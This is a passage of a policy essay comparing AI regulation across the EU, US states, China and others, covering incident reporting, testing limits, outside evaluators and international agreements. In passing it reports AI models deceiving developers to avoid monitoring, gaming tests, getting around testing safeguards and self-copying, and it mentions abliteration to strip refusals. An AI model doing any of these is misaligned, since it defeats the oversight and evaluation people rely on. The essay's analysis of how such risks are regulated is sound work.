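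| The model seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, causing $100 million of damage but no injuries | No duty | No duty | 2 days |
| The model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, which greatly increased catastrophic risk but has not yet caused harm | 15 days | 72 hours | No fixed deadline |

The states leave out the stolen weights because their definition covers theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. They leave out the damage to the grid because it falls far short of their $1 billion threshold. But neither approach is stricter in every respect, since only the states cover the last case. The EU's deadlines depend on actual harm or a security breach, while the states' rules also cover some near misses.

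The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses the same test as New York. A company that spends three weeks investigating whether an event meets the legal definition could therefore miss New York's deadline and still argue in California that it had only just discovered the incident. The EU's deadlines under the code start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

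China has the shortest reporting deadlines, which come from its general rules on cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These rules would cover a major attack on an AI service, but not necessarily a model that deceives its developer.

California, New York and Illinois keep the individual reports they receive confidential, but will publish anonymised summaries each year. The first summaries are due from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

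### Copied text and independent similarity

For most of the reforms in the six cases, researchers had to infer copying from the timing. With AI laws they can compare the wording, which leaves little doubt that American states copied from one another. New York and Illinois use California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including its thresholds of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. They also use its thresholds for computing power and revenue. All three laws list the ten topics that a safety framework must cover in the same order, out of more than 3.6 million possible orders.

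Shared oddities are even better evidence, because legislators are unlikely to invent them separately. Each law requires a developer to publish a report on its website and to include the website itself among the details in the report. New York also seems to have kept a cross-reference that only makes sense in California's law. SB 53's transparency section requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and a later clause exempts those summaries from public disclosure by citing that section. New York moved the requirement to its reporting section, but its exemption still cites the transparency section.

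The history is also consistent with states borrowing from California. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York had already passed its own version of the RAISE Act, then replaced it with a text much closer to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) proposed a public computing cluster called "ILCompute", after California's "CalCompute". Another Illinois bill repeated a California finding that smaller companies' models might need "additional legislation" in future. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the final law as modelled on those of California and New York.

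Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. But no agreement bound the states to common rules, so imitation describes the process better than harmonisation. The states also changed what they copied. California asks companies to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York asks them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it.

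The 72-hour deadline in New York's law is, by itself, weak evidence of where New York got it, because the same number appears elsewhere. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* notes that SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained the deadline, though California later dropped it. EU privacy law also sets a 72-hour limit for reporting data breaches, and New York's financial regulator has used the same limit for cyberattacks since 2017. The 15-day period shared by California's law and the EU's code is also weak evidence of a common source.

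The threshold of 10²⁶ operations appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, then in California's SB 1047 and SB 53. South Korea chose it later, which suggests it borrowed the number. But it may have reached the same number independently, because governments that prefer powers of ten and want to cover only the largest models have few options.

The similarity between the European and Californian rules is harder to explain. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds many of the same obligations in the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws, including risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting. But the EU's definitions, threshold and most of its deadlines are different, and its rules have none of the oddities that the American laws share. Both governments could have turned developers' existing practices into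 rules without copying each other. SB 53 states that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and European officials had the same companies' practices to refer to when they wrote their code.

Labelling rules look more like independent responses to the same problem. The European Commission proposed requiring disclosure of deepfakes in 2021, and China adopted its own rules the next year, before the EU had finished its law. Realistic fake images and voices were spreading in both places. China's requirement for both visible and hidden labels, and its use of the internet regulator, fit its existing system for controlling online content. South Korea's "high-impact" category is probably less independent, since it resembles the EU's "high-risk" category and came later.

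### What the rules are meant to prevent

Rules with the same name can have different purposes. A risk assessment under California's SB 53 covers ways a model could cause mass casualties or enormous damage. The EU's AI Act also covers health, safety and fundamental rights more generally, so a recruitment system that unfairly rejects women is a problem under the Act, though it would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. South Korea and Japan put more weight on promoting their AI industries, and Japan leaves nearly all safety decisions to companies.

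China's rules, like the others, are meant to protect the public. They prohibit discrimination, for example, and require providers to protect personal data. But they are also meant to protect the government. The Interim Measures ban content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. If a chatbot available to the public wrote an essay calling for an end to one-party rule, its Chinese provider would have to remove the essay and correct the model, while the three American frontier laws would not require a developer to report the essay.

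The difference also affects what regulators see before a release. Suppose a company trains a model that could help design a biological weapon and uses it only for its own research. In California, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. China's Interim Measures apply only once the company offers the model to the public. If the company then launches a chatbot in China, the required assessment covers the chatbot's political statements in far more detail than California's law does.

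## Whether AI regimes should be expected to produce similar outcomes

AI regimes differ in their duties, penalties and purposes, but most are too new to show whether their results also differ. A forecast has to treat legal duties, company practice and harm separately, because in the older cases similarity in one was a poor predictor of similarity in the next.

### Outcomes that researchers could compare

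| Outcome | What researchers could measure | Data in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Who tests a model, for which risks and for how long | Reports by developers and outside evaluators | Developers decide much of what becomes public |
| Serious incidents | Incidents per model or per million users | Databases that rely mainly on news reports | Many incidents never reach the news |
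| Access to models | Which models people can use, and how soon | Release dates and lists of supported countries | Access can bring both benefit and harm |
| Misuse | Fraud, cyberattacks and other crimes committed with AI | Developers' reports on accounts they have closed | Better detection looks like more misuse |
| Harm to users | Injuries, losses and unfair decisions | Lawsuits, complaints and surveys | It is often unclear whether AI was the cause |

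Testing has the best data, though it is strictly a company practice and not an outcome. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that the American and British governments' AI institutes and several private evaluators had tested its o3 model. They received early versions and the planned release version. Because both institutes tested the same model, a count of tests by country would include it twice. Neither test shows that users in either country became safer.

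Incident data are much weaker. Even when the American states start publishing anonymised summaries, researchers may not be able to tell whether an incident counted by one state was also counted by another government.

Access to AI models already differs between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and in 2024 Meta excluded developers based in the EU from the licence for its new image-reading models, citing uncertainty about European regulation.

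### One model in many countries

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in every million conversations. In a year, people in country A have 400 million conversations with it and people in country B have 100 million, so there are 400 harmful answers in A and 100 in B. Country A then passes a law that forces the developer to improve the model. Because the developer sells the same model everywhere, the improvement halves the rate in both countries. The next year there are 200 harmful answers in A and 50 in B.

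The law prevented 250 harmful answers, 50 of them in a country that took no action. But a researcher who compared the two countries would find that their rates of harmful answers were identical in each year, and might conclude that the law had no effect. Similar outcomes across health systems could mean that the designs performed alike or that the data were poor. Across AI regimes, they could also mean that one country's law improved outcomes in the others. Comparing the two years would show the improvement, but it would be hard to attribute it to the law because developers constantly change their models for many reasons.

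Some comparisons avoid this problem. Developers can switch age checks and labels on or off by country. Employers choose their own recruitment systems, which can differ between countries even when the underlying model is the same. Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below a legal threshold, such as California's revenue threshold of $500 million, though very few frontier developers are near it.

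Rare harms also make regimes hard to compare. Suppose one regime has four serious incidents a year and another has two, and the incidents are independent. Researchers would need about 68 incidents in total, or more than 11 years of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If one regime had an incident every five years and the other had one every ten, researchers would need more than 220 years of data. We will probably never be able to compare national regimes on the worst harms by counting incidents.

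### The Brussels effect

A few companies, most of them in the United States, train the most capable models. China's DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If people in 100 countries use the products of five developers, their governments are trying to influence the same five sets of safeguards.

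One government's rules may then be enough to change products everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*, because the EU has often been that government. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* sets out the conditions for it. The EU needs a large market, the ability to enforce its rules, and rules strict enough that meeting them usually satisfies other governments too. Regulation must not greatly reduce demand for the product, and making a separate version for the EU must be impractical.

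The effect is *de facto* when companies choose to follow EU rules outside the EU, and *de jure* when other governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby for them. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes both from a law's direct application to foreign companies. An American developer that follows the AI Act for its customers in France is obeying the law, whereas the de facto effect occurs if it chooses to follow the Act for its customers in Brazil as well.

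The last condition matters most for AI, because a developer can easily vary some parts of its product by region but not others. Suppose testing a model for the EU costs $20 million. If the developer trains one model for the whole world, users everywhere get the tested model at no extra cost. Suppose the EU also requires a warning that reduces use by 1%. If the developer earns $10 billion a year outside the EU, showing the warning there would cost it about $100 million a year, while a setting that limits the warning to the EU might cost $1 million. The same law could improve testing worldwide and have no effect on warnings outside the EU.

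Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected both a de facto and a de jure effect for parts of the EU's planned law. They thought large American technology companies would be especially likely to apply the rules for high-risk systems outside the EU. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* was more doubtful, expecting the rules to affect systems built into international platforms but not the many systems that companies build for a local market. Neither forecast can be tested on high-risk systems yet, because the rules for them are not in force.

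*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* notes that Bradford found the effect in competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, data protection and online hate speech. These precedents make it plausible for AI. But for the most capable models, developers could have influenced the EU instead, since they had published safety frameworks before it wrote its code of practice. The de jure effect looks weak in the United States, where New York and Illinois copied California's wording rather than the EU's.

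Countries that copy the EU's AI Act may also copy its weaknesses. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the Act follows the EU's approach to product safety, which offers limited protection for fundamental rights. If the Act became the world's standard, it could make some of the EU's own aims harder to achieve.

### What testing can establish

Every regulator faces the same limits on testing. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million attempts without a failure. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of request the testers had tried.

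Testers also have to find out what a model can do at its best, which takes time and skill. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, thought o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini would do better on its tests if testers put in more effort. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. It concluded that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

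Heads of state and government have since raised the problem in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where they warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards.

A strict law can require more tests but can't supply a method that nobody has invented. Every regime shares this constraint, so, like rising medical costs, it should mostly make their outcomes move in parallel. Better methods would help every regime, but those that tested more thoroughly could stay ahead.

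### Outside evaluators

Developers have adopted similar ways of letting outsiders check their models, mostly before any law required it. According to OpenAI, outside groups have evaluated early versions of its models since GPT-4. They examined GPT-5's ability to deceive people, work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, covering strategic deception and sabotage.

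Evaluators now also examine how developers use AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, so its participation is some evidence that company practice can converge even where companies disagree about regulation.

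Some of this work has had practical results. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development, and published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

The arrangements became more similar in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information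 and ask for delays.

The two companies may have made similar announcements a month apart because METR works with both, rather than because one imitated the other. An evaluator that asks everyone for the same access will tend to get similar agreements. Legal pressure may also have contributed, since both companies had signed the EU's code, which covers outside evaluation, and Illinois had just passed its audit requirement.

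METR also keeps a list of common elements in developers' safety policies, last updated in December 2025. Such a list makes the policies look alike because it leaves out anything found in only one company's policy. It also covers only what companies have promised, so two developers that promise to test for cyberattacks would look the same even if one tested for three months and the other for three days.

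### Rivalry, computing power and open weights

Competition gives developers a reason to shorten their tests. METR had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, although OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. A developer that delays a release by two months for extra testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so common practice could settle at a low standard. Competition therefore discourages developers from converging on strict testing, but it less clearly discourages them from converging at all.

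Governments compete too. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, complained that Trump seemed to care only about beating China (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026). Governments that fear falling behind may agree on common AI rules and then delay them, as has happened with bank capital rules.

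Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones, partly because American export controls limit the advanced chips they can buy. If DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag is right, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model in January would appear in a Chinese one between April and July. The risks from the two countries' models would therefore differ on any given date, even if both were growing at the same rate. A developer with less computing power also has less to spare for testing.

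Several developers, including DeepSeek, publish their model weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Users can then alter the weights to stop a model refusing dangerous requests, a technique called *abliteration*. The developer's worldwide standard no longer protects anyone from the altered copy, and the developer can't withdraw that copy.

Open weights can reduce differences between countries in both good and bad ways. They make access more equal by letting a small company in a poor country use nearly the same models as a large one in a rich country. They also expose countries with strict and lax rules to the same misuse, because a criminal in one country can use an altered model to attack people in another. Harm could therefore become more similar across countries, and the most careful governments could lose control over it.

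Different political aims should have a more lasting effect. Chinese regulators test chatbots for political content, so a Chinese user and a Canadian user may get very different answers about an election even from equally capable models. Better testing won't remove that difference, because the Chinese government doesn't regard it as a failure.

Feedback should correct visible AI harms more reliably than hidden ones. When a chatbot gives many people bad medical advice, users complain, and the developer can correct the model in every country within days. That correction doesn't depend on each government learning its own lesson, as winter protection for power stations did. But a stolen model or a gradual loss of human control may cause no visible harm for years. In the feedback model, the system then has no measure of its distance from the target, and the first clear sign of a problem may come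 too late for correction.

### The Paris Call

Several governments have tried to agree on common standards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms.

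Seven weeks later, President Macron of France hosted a meeting where participants agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine governments and nine companies.

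The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that there are no shared limits on risk.

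| | Basel III | Paris Call | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | No | No | No |
| Common numerical standards | Minimum capital ratios and an output floor | None | None |
| Checks on whether members comply | The Basel Committee grades national rules | None so far | None announced |
| Participation | Most major financial centres | Nine governments and nine companies, without the US or China | The two leading AI powers only |

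The Paris Call is a very weak form of harmonisation, because its obligations are neither precise nor enforceable. The signatories promised "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities set or recognise, so two governments with quite different standards could both keep that promise. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which is weaker than the mandatory testing the 21 countries had wanted. Even the Basel standards, which are much more precise, left large differences between banks.

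The Paris Call may matter more for measurement. If evaluators published their results in one format, researchers could compare models tested by different groups and see some differences that poor data now hide. The call may also affect American practice without the American government's involvement, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it.

### The talks between the United States and China

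In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. Export controls on chips were not part of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The summit between Trump and Xi later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But both governments then announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

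Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that there was no commitment to slow development and quotes his warning that "our approach to every challenge likewise will not always converge". Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observes that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. Being "involved" could mean that a general approves an AI system's targets one at a time or a thousand at once.

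These talks are transnational communication rather than harmonisation, since neither government has to change any rule. They could still affect outcomes, even if the two regimes become no more alike. If a Chinese developer discovered that its model had copied itself to outside computers, a prompt warning might let American companies check for the same problem. The alert channel could also stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

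### What happened to data protection

Data protection is the closest precedent for AI regulation, because it also concerned a new technology that crossed borders. Colin Bennett concluded in 1988 that Europe and the United States had converged on much the same policy. A British committee in 1972 and the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare in 1973 both recommended safeguards such as letting people see and correct their records. *The Transatlantic Relationship and the future Global Governance* calls the two sets of principles remarkably similar, but finds it impossible to tell whether one committee influenced the other. Later contacts are better documented. The experts who drafted the Council of Europe's 1981 convention on personal data worked closely with those drafting the OECD's guidelines.

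Similar principles didn't lead to similar laws. The American Privacy Act of 1974 covered federal agencies, and Congress added separate laws for particular industries. European countries mostly passed general laws that also covered private companies, and set up dedicated authorities to enforce them. In *Transatlantic Data Privacy Law*, Schwartz and Peifer describe a lasting difference in purpose between EU law, which treats privacy as a right, and American law, which protects consumers in a market for data.

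Shortly before Bennett returned to the subject in *Convergence revisited* (1997), the EU gave other countries a strong reason to change their privacy rules. Its 1995 directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without "adequate" protection. Schwartz (2013) regards the power to block such transfers as a source of the EU's influence over privacy elsewhere. Brookings' *None of Your Business*, based on interviews with over 100 people, warned that the adequacy requirement could lead to a trade war.

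The European Union and the United States worked around their differences over data privacy. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, American companies could receive European data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. The agreement was an attempt at a functional equivalent, so the United States didn't need a general privacy law. After the attacks of September 2001, according to the political scientist Tarrow, Europe and the United States grew more alike in a different way, as both adopted more intrusive security measures. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. A third arrangement followed in 2023.

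Meanwhile the EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in other regions from its Irish terms to its American ones, which took them outside the GDPR. Both companies faced the same law, so the Brussels effect also depends on what a company would lose by applying one standard everywhere.

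Many governments copied the GDPR. China's 2021 law on personal information shares much of the GDPR's structure, but the Chinese state still has wide access to people's data. In the United States, by contrast, California and then other states passed their own privacy laws.

Bennett's finding holds up fairly well for principles but poorly for enforcement. A researcher who compared AI laws in 2026 by checking which ones mention risk assessment could make a similar mistake, since laws that share a requirement may enforce it differently. Data protection laws also faced stronger pressure to converge than AI laws do now. The EU could cut off data flows to a country whose laws it considered inadequate, but the AI Act regulates only the products and companies within its scope. A foreign government can leave AI unregulated, and its companies can still sell compliant models in Europe.

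Nobody has established whether people's privacy became more equal, and it would be hard to do with the available data. When a country starts requiring companies to report data breaches, the number of reported breaches rises even if no more data is leaking than before. As new reporting laws take effect, AI incident figures will have the same problem.

### Expectations for duties, practice and harm

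By 2030, more governments will probably require frontier developers to assess serious risks and report incidents. Convergence should be clearest among the EU, the American states and the countries that signed the Paris Call. Thresholds, deadlines and penalties will probably converge much less, as Holzinger and Knill's theory predicts, and China's political requirements should remain distinctive. This forecast would have underestimated harmonisation if the United States, China and the EU signed a binding agreement with common thresholds and inspections. It would have overestimated convergence if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their duties and the EU repealed its duties for general-purpose models.

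Among the largest Western developers, company practice will probably converge faster than law, because they sell one model in many countries and share evaluators. Most will probably let outsiders test their models before release and have some access to their internal systems, though the depth of testing may still differ greatly. Evidence against this expectation would include developers routinely selling less-tested versions of the same model in countries with weaker laws, or several of them ending their evaluators' access once a rival moved ahead. Chinese developers' practice is harder to predict. Regular, comparable outside reports on their most capable models would be evidence that common practice had spread beyond the West.

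Rates of everyday harm per conversation with the same hosted model should be fairly similar between countries and should move together when the developer changes the model. Some differences will remain because safeguards often work less well in languages with little training data. If rates stayed far apart for several years in countries with the same language and similar users, national regimes would matter more than forecast here. Harm from local uses such as recruitment should vary more between countries, because employers, courts and regulators can change how people use a system without changing the model. If harm rates from these uses steadily grew closer in countries with different laws, that would be evidence of real convergence in outcomes.

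There is no good basis for forecasting whether different AI regimes will be similarly effective at preventing catastrophic harm. A period without a disaster could be due to good regulation or luck, and a single disaster could affect many countries whatever their laws. Evidence about near misses could make a forecast possible if developers reported them consistently enough to show that some regimes caught dangerous failures earlier than others.
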